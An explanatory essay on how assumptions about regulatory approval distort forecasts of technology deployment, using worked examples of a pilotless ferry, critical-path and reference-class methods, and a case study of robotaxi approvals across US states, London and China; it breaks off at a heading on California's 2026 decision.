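# How assumed regulatory bottlenecks distort forecasts of technology deployment

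## How a regulator enters a technology forecast

A deployment forecast predicts when people will use a technology outside the laboratory, and how many. Companies use these forecasts to raise money and plan production, and governments use them to plan roads, hospitals and laws. A complete forecast specifies a product, an event, a place and a date, and may give the probability that the event will happen by then. For example, "A ferry with no crew aboard will carry paying passengers in at least one European port by the end of 2032" can turn out right or wrong, while "Pilotless ferries are coming" is incomplete because it specifies only a product.

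Many technologies cannot reach the public until a government body approves them. A forecast of when they will be in use therefore includes an assumption about regulators, even if it is unstated. A forecaster who leaves the regulator out in effect assumes no regulatory delay. Readers can't easily see this assumption because a single date combines it with assumptions about engineering, money and demand.

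### Approval, launch and scale

Approval is the formal legal permission a firm needs before it may sell or use a product. Launch is the first sale or use open to the public, in any one place. Scale is use by a stated share of the possible users. Suppose a maritime agency gives a company its permit for a pilotless ferry in March 2029. The company still has to hire shore staff and insure the boat, and it sells its first ticket to the public that November. Pilotless boats make a tenth of the harbour's crossings in 2036. The question "When will pilotless ferries arrive?" then has three defensible answers, so a forecaster who says 2029 and one who says 2036 may not disagree.

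Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing a method from making products, and both from adoption, which is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. They argue that adoption means use rather than availability, so even a free product that everyone can open on the same day has to wait while people change their habits. Their example also shows why forecasters need to state what share counts as scale. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Generative AI would have reached scale if a forecaster had set the threshold at a third of adults, but not at a tenth of work hours.

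Adoption figures depend as much on the place as on the measure used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Between launch and scale, adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book brought together research on how innovations spread, explained the curve by the way some people adopt early and others follow them. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) covers a large family of mathematical models that describe the same pattern. Before launch, forecasters have no curve to extend, so they rely on analogies with older products or on judgement, including surveys of what people intend to buy. According to *Predicting consumer-technology ownership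 without a diffusion history* (2026), such surveys overestimate what people go on to do. A pre-launch forecast of when a technology will reach scale is therefore less reliable than a forecast of when it will launch, even if the regulator behaves exactly as expected.

Much of what slows adoption is mundane. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column on the tendency to overestimate a technology's short-run effects, lists purchasing procedures, compatibility checks, training and staff who resist changing their routines. Governments can also slow adoption after approval without forbidding anything. In the hospital market studied in *Paying for Progress* (2026), the government can keep the price of a new procedure the same as that of the one it replaces for years, even though the new one costs more. Hospitals there had a different reason to adopt the new procedure, because offering it attracted more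 patients, including some who then received the old one. A forecaster could not have learned about these delays and incentives from the approval date.

### Rules before sale and rules after harm

A regulatory gate is a legal requirement that a product be approved before it is deployed, unlike a law that only punishes harm afterward. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the best-known kind, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regime for new medicines. The regulator requires the firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell the medicine. A gate needs both the required tests and the power to refuse. Executive Order 14110, issued in the US in 2023, required AI developers to report certain test results, but a duty to report is not a gate if the regulator cannot refuse approval.

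Carpenter and Ezell add that the main cost of such a regime lies in the experiments that come before the decision. A firm "waiting for the regulator" may therefore be years away from having anything for the regulator to decide. The law still lengthens that period, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Counting only the months between application and decision understates the delay the law causes, while counting all the testing overstates it, since a careful firm would have done some of it anyway.

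*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares authorisation before sale with two kinds of rule that apply later. Under liability, a firm that sells a harmful product pays for the damage. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority can order a product off the market once the evidence against it is strong enough. Sectors mix these tools differently. Ordinary consumer goods need little approval but face a serious threat of lawsuits. Aircraft face the same threat and fairly lenient certification. Drugs must go through demanding clinical trials, but liability is rare. Time to market varies accordingly. On average, drugs take twelve years from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval and medical devices take three to seven, while tests of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner took less than two years.

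Where a product needs no approval before launch, there is no approval date to forecast, and the firm chooses when to launch. But rules that apply after launch can still affect that choice, so a forecast should not assume that the law causes no delay. In a mathematical model by Henry and colleagues, the firm knows that bad news after launch may end its sales. If testing costs little enough, a firm that could be ordered to withdraw its product launches later than one that could have to pay damages, even when both rules would remove the product at the same point, because testing longer before launch postpones the day when the firm might lose the market.

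A general rule also need not apply to every product, because a regulator can grant a waiver, or exemption, which is case-by-case permission to depart from the rule. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, offers waivers to drone pilots who can show that they will fly safely by other means (*Part 107 Waivers*). If maritime law requires a captain on board, a waiver could let a single company run a single route without one.

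A jurisdiction is a territory with its own regulator or rules, such as a US state or a country. Launch means the first public use in any one place, so it needs only one willing jurisdiction. Scale generally needs many, or a few large ones. A law that barely matters to a launch forecast can therefore be decisive for a forecast of scale.

### Three assumptions

The guess about regulators commonly takes one of three forms, and each pushes a forecast wrong in its own way.

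Some forecasts assume that the regulator will block the product. For example, a forecaster might predict that no pilotless ferry will carry the public before 2045 because the law requires a captain aboard. If a port in a country with no such law opens a service in 2031, the forecast is too late. Regulators do sometimes block products for decades, but it is a mistake to assume that today's law in one place will apply everywhere and in every later year, without asking who could change it, waive it or operate where it doesn't apply.

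A forecast may also assume that the regulator will keep its timetable. If a maritime agency promises ferry rules for 2028, a forecaster copies that year as the launch date, and the agency publishes the rules in 2031, the forecast is too early. An official date is a plan made by people with reasons to sound prompt, and it usually covers only the agency's own step. Forecasters like to use it because it is public and specific, and seems to come from the people who control the outcome. An agency can also finish ahead of its plan, which makes a forecast based on the timetable too late.

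The remaining assumption is that the regulator is the only obstacle left. Suppose a company blames slow permits for the delay in launching its crewless ferries, but after the permit arrives the boats stay tied up for two more years because no dock can moor a vessel without a deckhand. A forecaster who accepted the company's explanation would have blamed the wrong cause. The permit mattered only if getting it earlier would have brought the first trip forward.

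Regulation and engineering are not cleanly separate causes of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that safety strictly limits how fast AI can be adopted for uses with serious consequences, and that regulation often enforces those limits. On that view, a boat may be refused a permit because it still hits things. Without the agency, a careful operator would wait anyway, though a careless one might not. Someone who thinks the agency is merely cautious will expect reform to speed up deployment a great deal, while someone who thinks the agency has found a real fault will expect reform to cause accidents or change little.

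A forecast can give the correct date even when its assumption about the regulator is wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a ferry will launch in 2033 because permits will be slow, and it does launch in 2033, but unfinished docks caused the delay. The forecast scores well, so the forecaster keeps assuming that permits are the bottleneck and will predict too late a date the next time, when the docks are ready.

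### Medians, ranges and reference classes

A forecast that gives only one date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, asks its users to answer "when" questions by spreading probability over a range of dates. The median and the 80% range summarise this spread. The median is the date or number that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The 80% range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on either side. A forecaster who gives the ferry a median of 2032 and an 80% range of 2029 to 2041 thinks there is a 10% chance that it launches before 2029 and a 10% chance that it launches after 2041 or never.

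Half of all outcomes should fall later than a good forecaster's median, so a launch in 2034 is no evidence that the forecaster misjudged the agency. A launch in 2028 is some evidence, and several launches outside the stated ranges would be much stronger evidence.

Ranges for dates are usually lopsided because an event cannot happen before today but can be delayed indefinitely or never happen. If a forecaster gives 15% to "never", only 85% of the probability falls on actual dates, so there is no 90th-percentile date and the range should be written with no upper end.

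The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* forecasts the actions of regulators themselves. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The range from 2028 to 2034 covers only the middle half of the probability, so an 80% range would be wider. It extends four years past the 2030 median but only two years before it. Because the question covered only initial releases, it did not count the US government's June 12 order suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already public.

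Forecasts from a group can also look more certain than the forecasters are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The spread of the experts' medians around that figure greatly understates their uncertainty, because it measures how far they disagree with one another and not how unsure each of them is. Murphy and colleagues warn that it is not a confidence interval. When they pooled the experts' full distributions, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and the experts' individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variation.

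The best source for the width of a forecast range is usually a reference class, a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely or how slow something is. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the method in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, establishes how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. In practice, the last step means moving the first guess toward the class average and widening the range toward the spread of the class.

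Suppose the ferry company expects its permit in 12 months. The agency has ruled on twenty earlier unusual vessels, with a median time of 30 months. Two of those rulings took less than 14 months and two took more than 60, so the company's estimate is below the range covering the middle 80% of cases. The estimate may still be right, but the company now needs to explain what makes its boat different.

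Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years. If 60% of teams finish, half of all teams have finished only when five-sixths of the finishers have, somewhere near the top of the seven-to-ten-year range. A reference class made up only of successes would give an earlier median and leave out the chance of never finishing.

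Reference class forecasting is harder to apply to new technologies, as Flyvbjerg concedes, because they have few close precedents. A pilotless ferry, for example, could be compared with new ships, driverless trains or lifts. In remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised picking several classes and thinking harder if their statistics differ.

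Each case also needs evidence that it belongs in a class about regulators. "Approval was slow" can mean slower than the agency's target, slower than the company promised investors, or slower than an earlier product, and the same approval can be late by one of these standards and early by another. Showing that an approval came faster or slower than expected requires a forecast dated before the event and a record of when the regulator acted.

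## Separate the steps and find which one sets the date

Bengio and colleagues report that healthcare AI systems with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. The figure may well be right, but nobody can tell from it how much of the delay comes from regulatory approval. A quicker review may save almost no time if hospitals train their physicians during the review, but if they wait for approval before they start, every month cut from the review is a month cut from the total.

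*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that could match people at most kinds of work, groups obstacles in the same way. Its "slow diffusion" position combines regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure. Two people who hold that position could disagree completely about what would happen if a government repealed the approval law. To settle the disagreement, a forecaster has to estimate separately how long each obstacle would take to clear.

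### The order of the steps

Four steps are enough for most products: working technology, approval, production and demand. For the pilotless ferry, these are an uncrewed boat that can cross a harbour and moor, a permit, the docks and the fleet, and passengers who will buy tickets. The forecaster gives each step a range of durations and notes what has to finish before it can start. Steps that can overlap run in parallel, and the rest run in sequence.

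The law sometimes fixes the order of the steps. If an agency accepts applications only with results from sea trials, approval has to wait until the technology has been through those trials. In other cases the order depends on money. The ferry company could build its docks before it has a permit, but it would lose the investment if the agency refused. A launch needs only one boatload of passengers, so demand matters much less for launching than for scaling up.

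*Best Practice 6*, a chapter of the scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the critical path as the longest continuous sequence of activities, which determines the earliest possible finish. Float is the time an activity can slip before it delays the finish. In the guide's example, builders spend two days on kitchen cabinets and, at the same time, one day on laundry-room cabinets, and both must be done before the plumbing fixtures go in. The laundry-room cabinets have a day of float, but any delay to the kitchen cabinets delays the house. GAO warns that an important activity is not necessarily critical, and that a mundane one such as training can delay the finish. Similarly, a legally required permit can have years of float.

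A binding constraint is a step whose earlier completion would bring deployment forward. An analyst can find it by shortening one step on paper, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the launch date moves. Every step in a sequence passes this test, but among parallel steps only the one that finishes last does. If two tie for last, shortening either one alone doesn't move the date.

### Nine equally likely cases

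Suppose the boat will work in 2, 5 or 8 years and the permit will take 1, 4 or 7 years. Each duration is equally likely, and the two are independent, so knowing how long the boat took would not help anyone guess how long the permit will take. Leave production and demand aside for now. If the agency can start its review today, the company launches when the later of the two steps finishes, and the wait in years is:

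| | Permit takes 1 year | Permit takes 4 years | Permit takes 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat takes 2 years | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Boat takes 5 years | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Boat takes 8 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The nine waits add up to 54 years, so the mean is 6. The permit is the later step in only three cases, where the boat takes 2 years and the permit 4 or 7, or the boat takes 5 and the permit 7. If the government abolished the permit, the company would wait only for the boat, which takes 5 years on average, so the average saving would be 1 year. The savings would be 2, 5 and 2 years in those three cases and zero in the other six. Someone who promised that repeal would speed up the ferry would therefore probably be wrong, even though the expected gain is a year. Taking one year off every permit would save four months on average, because it would help in the same three cases.

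Now suppose the agency will not open a file until the boat works. The mean wait becomes 5 plus 4, or 9 years, and abolishing the permit saves 4. The agency is no slower than before, yet the delay it adds has quadrupled. Forecasters tend to argue about how long approval takes, but in this example, when approval can start matters more. Adding a year to every permit in the parallel case lengthens the mean wait by only four months, while making the permit wait for a working boat lengthens it by three years.

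Forecasting from averages alone can give the wrong date even when the steps are in the right order. The boat takes 5 years on average and the permit 4, but when they run in parallel, the mean time to launch is 6 years, the median is 7, and the permit sets the date a third of the time. A forecaster using only the averages would expect a launch in year 5, with the boat always the binding constraint. This is wrong because a step that finishes early cannot make up for a parallel step that finishes late.

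GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is only 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. Two older papers examine the same fault in PERT, a planning method that estimates project dates from uncertain step durations. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* attributes the method's optimistic completion dates and misidentified critical paths to its approximations. According to *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, the bias is considerable when parallel paths have similar means and large variances. A product's engineering and regulatory review fit that description when they take about equally long on average and both durations are highly uncertain.

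Splitting a forecast into steps can also make it too pessimistic. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* recounts how the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. The 2% may have been reasonable at the start, and the more likely error was to assume that Trump would still have only an even chance at each of the last two stages after passing the first four.

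The ferry has the same problem. The boat and the permit each have a two-thirds chance of being ready by year 5, so the chance that both are ready is four-ninths if they are independent. But if a boat that works early also tends to pass inspection early, the chance of having the permit, given a working boat, is higher than two-thirds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in the essay, recommends giving up the method altogether. But for dates, it is enough to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones went as imagined.

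Production can matter more than the permit. Suppose the docks take three years to build and the company starts them only once it has both a working boat and a permit. If the permit review runs in parallel with the boat's development, the mean wait is 9 years, and abolishing the permit requirement cuts it to 8. If the requirement stays but the company starts the docks today, the mean wait is 6.1 years. The company has more to gain from building early than from repeal, if it can bear the risk of owning docks it may never use.

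### The first jurisdiction and the last

The ferry company does not have to launch at home. Suppose it applies today to three jurisdictions, each of which is equally likely to take 1, 4 or 7 years to approve the boat, independently of the others. Of the 27 possible combinations, 19 have a first approval in year 1, 7 in year 4 and 1 in year 7. The mean time to the first approval is (19 × 1 + 7 × 4 + 1 × 7) ÷ 27, which is 2 years. The mean time to the last approval, calculated the same way, is 6 years.

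The company still needs a boat, so in each case it can launch only when it has both the boat and its first approval. The mean time to a launch somewhere is then about 5.3 years, compared with 5 if no approval were needed. The delay was a year with a single regulator, and it is about three months with a choice of three. A service in all three places has to wait for the last approval and takes about 6.8 years.

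*Technology Forecasting*, an essay on why pessimists misjudge new inventions, generalises the point. Critics find one step that looks impossible and conclude that the technology will fail, even though it needs only one workable route. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several ways of refining uranium and plutonium at once because only one had to succeed. The essay allows an exception where every route depends on the same difficult step. For the ferry, that step is the boat, because a vessel that cannot moor will not work in any jurisdiction.

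The estimate of 5.3 years also depends on the three regulators being independent, and real regulators often are not. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, describe two ways medicines agencies use each other's work. Under reliance, an agency gives significant weight to another agency's assessment but makes its own decision. Under recognition, it accepts the other's decision. Even without an agreement, agencies' decisions can be linked because they use the same evidence. Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, followed 36 cancer drug approvals that the US granted first, through an expedited route. Later approvals in Europe, Australia and Japan rested on broadly similar evidence, often the same trials. A delay in a trial that all four regulators use would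 delay all four decisions.

The effect of copying on the forecast depends on which regulator the others copy. If two regulators wait for a particular third one and then follow at once, all three approve after 4 years on average. The launch then takes 6 years, as it did with one regulator, because the company can no longer launch wherever approval comes first. If the others instead follow whichever regulator approves first, the first approval still comes after 2 years and the others soon afterward. The launch still takes 5.3 years, but the service reaches all three places much sooner. A forecaster therefore needs to know which agencies move first.

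New products may get less help from these arrangements than ordinary ones. Britain promises a decision in 60 days under its fastest recognition route, but Skerritt and colleagues note that the route excludes first-in-class active substances and cell and tissue therapies. New Zealand's planned route requires approval by two major regulators. In the ferry example, a jurisdiction that waited for any two of the three would wait 4 years on average instead of 2.

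### When approval needs evidence from the technology

A review can rarely run entirely in parallel with development. A drug regulator, for instance, cannot decide before the firm has something to test. For the ferry, waiting until the boat works changes the answer for three jurisdictions even more than for one. The mean waits in years are:

| What the launch waits for | Reviews start today | Reviews start when the boat works |
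|---|---|---|
| No permit | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| First of three independent approvals | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| One regulator, or three that act together | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Last of three independent approvals | 6.8 | 11.0 |

With a choice of regulators, the permit delays a launch by three months if reviews can start today and by two years if they cannot. Most real cases fall in between. If a single agency starts its review one year before the boat is finished, the mean wait is 8 years, and abolishing the permit would shorten it by 3 years.

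Evidence can also show that the two durations are linked without showing whether the steps run in parallel or in sequence. Suppose a well-designed boat both works early and passes inspection easily, so that a 2-year boat always gets a 1-year permit, a 5-year boat a 4-year permit and an 8-year boat a 7-year permit. If the steps run in parallel, the boat is always ready after the permit, and abolishing the permit saves no time. If they run in sequence, the mean wait is still 9 years, because linking the durations does not change the mean of their sum. But the extremes become more likely. Waits of 3, 9 and 15 years each have a one-in-three chance, whereas a 15-year wait had a one-in-nine chance when the steps were independent.

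### Scoring a past forecast

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites work by Fye and coworkers, who judged about 38% to 39% of technology forecasts successful when they looked up to ten years ahead, and only 14% of longer-range forecasts. Success rates like these don't show which step went wrong, so a scorer also needs a date for every step.

Suppose that in January 2015 a ferry company published a schedule for its first route, and events then went as follows. The slip is the actual date minus the forecast date.

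| Event | Forecast | Actual | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat passes sea trials | January 2017 | January 2018 | 12 months |
| Company applies for permit | January 2017 | March 2018 | 14 months |
| Agency grants permit | January 2018 | March 2020 | 26 months |
| Builders finish docks | January 2018 | September 2020 | 32 months |
| First public trip | March 2018 | November 2020 | 32 months |

The permit came 26 months late because the company applied 14 months late and the agency's review took 24 months instead of the scheduled 12. The filing date separates the company's delay from the agency's. *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs*, a study of imported medicines in China, uses the filing date in the same way. It treats the gap between a firm's American and Chinese applications as a reflection of the firm's decision, and the time from the Chinese application to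 approval as a reflection of the agency's performance.

Review times can overstate or understate how long the agency itself takes. Kim and colleagues count the days an agency spends waiting for the firm to answer its questions as review time, so a long review may include the firm's delay. Skerritt and colleagues point out that published review times usually leave out the checks an agency makes before it accepts an application.

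The scorer then checks whether the product was ready while it waited. In March 2020 the ferry company had a boat and a permit but no docks. The docks took six more months, and rehearsals with passengers, which needed both the docks and the permit, took another two. The permit was more than two years late, but it was not the binding constraint, because the first trip would still have been in November 2020 if the agency had granted the permit a year earlier.

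If the builders instead finish the docks in January 2019, the boat and the docks stand idle for 14 months until the permit arrives, and the first trip takes place in May 2020. Without the permit requirement, the first trip would have taken place in March 2019, so the requirement delayed it by 14 months, even though the permit was 26 months late. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), which gives guidance on disputes over late building projects, notes this limit of "but-for" analysis. Removing one delay makes the finish earlier only as far as the next-longest path allows.

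Readiness is uncertain evidence, because a firm that expects a late permit has no reason to hurry. The protocol describes contractors who slow down non-critical work to match a delayed critical job, and recommends that they give notice and explain why. The permit was not to blame if the docks were late because the steel supplier went bankrupt, but it was if the company held back the building contract until the permit seemed assured. Contracts, hiring records and statements made before the outcome can distinguish the two explanations. A company's later statements about its regulator are much weaker evidence.

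### Late approvals and famous cases

Forecasters can easily mistake a late approval for the cause of a late launch, because the approval has a public date and often comes shortly before the first sale. The Society of Construction Law works through a similar dispute. A contractor's own failure delays a building from 21 January to 25 February. Separately, the customer orders a change that would by itself have caused a delay from 1 to 14 February. One view is that both parties caused the delay in those two weeks, because each would have caused it without the other. The other is that only the contractor did, because the building would have been late anyway. The society recommends the second view, which recent lower-court decisions in England support, though it admits that an appeal court might disagree. The choice is easier for a forecaster than for a judge, because the forecaster is trying to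 predict what would change if the regulator moved faster. In this dispute, the building would have been finished on the same date even if the customer had caused no delay.

Skerritt and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Eli Lilly, conclude that many countries approve medicines later mainly because firms apply elsewhere first, usually in the US. In 2022 the median gap between a firm's first application and its application to the European Union's agency was 66 days, and for Switzerland's agency it was 270. Regulation may still cause some of this delay, because some countries require local clinical trials or other paperwork before a firm can apply. In Project Orbis, a US-led programme in which several countries review cancer drugs together, the Australian agency received applications 395 days sooner than it did for other cancer drugs, but its own reviews took 23 days longer.

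Choosing which forecasts to score introduces another error. Scholars had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all five governments had repressed or co-opted organised labour, and concluded that this helped growth. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) rated labour repression on a four-point scale in a much larger group of developing countries and compared the ratings with growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared, with repression accounting for about 7% of the variation in growth and the slope slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but the earlier studies had left them out. Geddes does not conclude that repression has no effect, because comparing two variables can miss a relationship that other factors hide.

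The same reasoning applies to regulators. Suppose 40 new products needed approval and 60 did not, and a quarter of each group launched more than five years late. Ten of the late products needed approval and fifteen did not. An author who studies only the ten will find a slow regulator in every case, but will be wrong to conclude that approval requirements make products late. Choosing cases by sector can mislead in a similar way. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression seemed to explain more than half the variation in growth. *Insights and Pitfalls* explains that selection bias is a concern even for researchers who are interested in only a few cases and do not want to generalise.

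The remedy is to draw up the list before looking at the outcomes, such as every application an agency received in one year, or every launch date that firms in an industry announced. The list must also include products that never arrived. By the end of January 2025, regulators in Europe had approved 28 of the 36 cancer drugs that Kim and colleagues followed, those in Australia 20 and those in Japan 15. The study's median delays cover only drugs that the later agency had approved, so the 21 drugs not approved in Japan do not lengthen the Japanese figure.

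Robotaxis, drones, gene therapies, fintech and Covid-19 vaccines are all well known partly because of their dealings with regulators. That makes their histories a poor guide to how often guesses about regulators go wrong, though they can show how it happens.

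## Check where approval is required: robotaxis

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The United States has no federal law specific to robotaxis, so states set most of the conditions for operating them. A company can sell rides in Phoenix while it waits for permission in San Diego. This lets forecasters compare the same product in places that require regulatory approval and places that don't.

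The forecaster first lists the places where companies might launch. For each one, they note which approval the law requires, who grants it and what it covers, because permission to test a car may not include permission to carry passengers or to charge them. They then record whether each company there is testing with a person at the wheel, testing with an empty driver's seat, offering free rides or charging for rides. If a company has made no more progress in places that require no approval than in places that do, regulation probably isn't holding it back.

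If robotaxis thrive in permissive places and are missing from strict ones, that is weaker evidence of a regulatory bottleneck, because companies also choose places for other reasons. Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* points out that an operator earns most where the next passenger is close by, and that the cost of depots and local staff may keep early services in large cities. Economics alone can explain why small towns in Arizona, a permissive state, have no robotaxis. So for each delay, the forecaster also has to ask whether a working vehicle was waiting for permission. Possible signs are that the same model already carries the public elsewhere or that finished cars are standing idle. Once approval is granted, the time until the first paid ride is often the best clue, since a company that opens within days must have had everything else ready.

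### What companies promised and forecasters expected

Three car makers missed the dates they set for robotaxis. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car in a ride-hailing service in 2021. In November 2017 General Motors (GM) told investors it would launch a driverless ride service in big cities in 2019. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, postponed its launch in July 2019, and Argo AI, which was building Ford's driving system, shut down in 2022.

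Musk added that Tesla would not have approval everywhere but would have it somewhere. He was right about the law, because Arizona was willing to allow driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. Ford, GM and Tesla could have gone there too, so slow regulators can't explain why they did not. Probably none of them had a car that could do the job.

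Forecasts from the period also included the dates and probabilities needed to score them. From July 2017 to August 2018, the Wharton School and the forecasting company Good Judgment ran a tournament with nearly 1,600 participants. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, reports the crowd's probabilities for its eight questions on autonomous vehicles. Five of the eight were about a product arriving or the rules changing.

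| Question | Early consensus | Later consensus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before 1 July 2018? | 75% | 15% by February | Yes, 13 March 2018 |
| Will the president sign a law allowing more exemptions for autonomous cars before 2018? | 30% | Near zero | No |
| Will GM test an autonomous car in New York City before 1 April 2018? | 70% | 35% in January | No |
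| How many companies will hold California permits for driverless tests on 1 July 2018? | 70% for one to three | 93% for none | None |
| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Traffic Jam Pilot before 20 July 2018? | Near zero | 20% at its peak | No |

The crowd did worst on Arizona. Forecasters who doubted Waymo cited uncertain technology, legal liability and public mistrust. The minority who got it right had looked at Arizona itself, where Waymo held a permit and its trials were well advanced. But the question's rules were loose. They counted rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider programme, and allowed a Waymo employee in the car as long as that person was not in the driver's seat. A launch by a stricter definition was still two and a half years away, so a forecaster who lost points for saying 15% may have understood the technology quite well.

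Forecasters made the opposite mistake about California. The state gained the power to approve driverless tests on 2 April 2018 and already had two applications, so most forecasters assumed the regulator would act promptly and expected at least one permit within three months. Waymo did not receive the first permit until October. The New York forecast fell for other reasons. Forecasters thought that GM was busy with its California tests and that winter weather would get in the way, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Three or four questions are too few to prove a pattern, but they show how a general attitude toward "regulation" can make a forecast too late for one state and too early for another.

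Most robotaxis never needed the federal exemption that Congress has considered expanding. A manufacturer needs one to sell cars without human controls, and the law caps exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each company. Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals, so the cap did not stop them. In 2017 the House unanimously passed a bill to raise the cap to 100,000, but the Senate's version died in 2018. A similar bill has not moved since a 12–11 subcommittee vote in February 2026. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), which a former Waymo engineer (2019–2020) writes and updates, put the chance of a federal law before 3 January 2027 at 10% in May and at 1% by November. Over the nine years of stalled bills, Waymo went from tests to more than 500,000 paid rides a week. A forecaster who assumed that this growth required a new federal law would have predicted it far too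 late.

### Five places compared

| Place | Permission for paid driverless rides | Record by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Ordinary ride-hailing rules | Public driverless service since October 2020; first paid rides in Waymo's newest vehicle |
| Texas | No state permit until a 2025 law added one | Waymo operates in Austin and Dallas; Tesla has 25 cars without a human supervisor in three cities |
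| California | Two state agencies must approve | About 357,000 Waymo rides a week in September |
| London | Vehicle order, city transport permit and safety review | Waymo tests with a specialist in the car |
| China | City by city | Baidu's Apollo Go gives about 250,000 rides a week, counting its cities abroad |

California has the strictest rules of any US state in the table, and it is also by far the largest market, with roughly three-quarters of Waymo's rides by FutureSearch's estimate. Electric Cars Report (2017) described an expert survey in which almost all respondents picked California as the state most likely to embrace automated, shared and electric cars. They were right about scale, although driverless rides launched first in Arizona. California's rules delayed the start of service there, but Waymo valued operating in the Bay Area and Los Angeles more than an easier approval process.

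Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and won approval to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco 34 months later, in August 2023. California's rules for such services dated from November 2020. Waymo applied in December 2022, so the final review took eight of the 34 months. The other 26 include the time Waymo needed to make its car work on San Francisco's streets and the time it spent satisfying another state agency. The public dates don't separate the two, so the exact delay is unknown, but the approval requirements added at least some months and certainly fewer than 34.

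The evidence is clearer for Tesla, which California's rules do not seem to be holding back. In California it carries passengers with a human driver. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) quotes a state official who said that Tesla holds the same kind of permit as a limousine company. Texas required no comparable approval when Tesla started there, yet FutureSearch counts only 25 unsupervised Tesla cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston, with 14 logged crashes. Musk has put off expansion until a new version of the software. If Tesla had a fleet ready for California, it would have put many more cars on the road in Texas.

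Slow regulation explains part of the delay to robotaxis in London, but Waymo's testing schedule may explain some of it too. Britain opened applications for its pilot scheme on 22 May 2026 and expects its permanent rules in the second half of 2027. Waymo had aimed for a commercial launch in 2026. FutureSearch now puts the first paid driverless ride in London at a median of February 2028, against August 2027 in its May forecast. As of October, every Waymo trial there still had a specialist in the car. In American cities, the company has needed 9 to 18 months to go from its first tests with an empty seat to a commercial service. If it had started such tests in London in October 2026 and needed no permit, the same pace would have led to a launch between July 2027 and April 2028, a period that includes FutureSearch's median. Waymo may be holding back the empty-seat tests because it lacks the legal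 order for them, in which case regulation explains more of the delay. A forecaster could find out by watching what Waymo does in the weeks after it gets the order.

Robotaxi companies in China need permission from each city, but cities that want a service can approve one quickly. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu, a Chinese internet company, charge for rides in cars with nobody but the passengers aboard, within about two months of California's first comparable approval. Forecasters therefore need to record how long each regulator has taken to grant approval, as well as whether its approval is required.

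### California's 2026 decision

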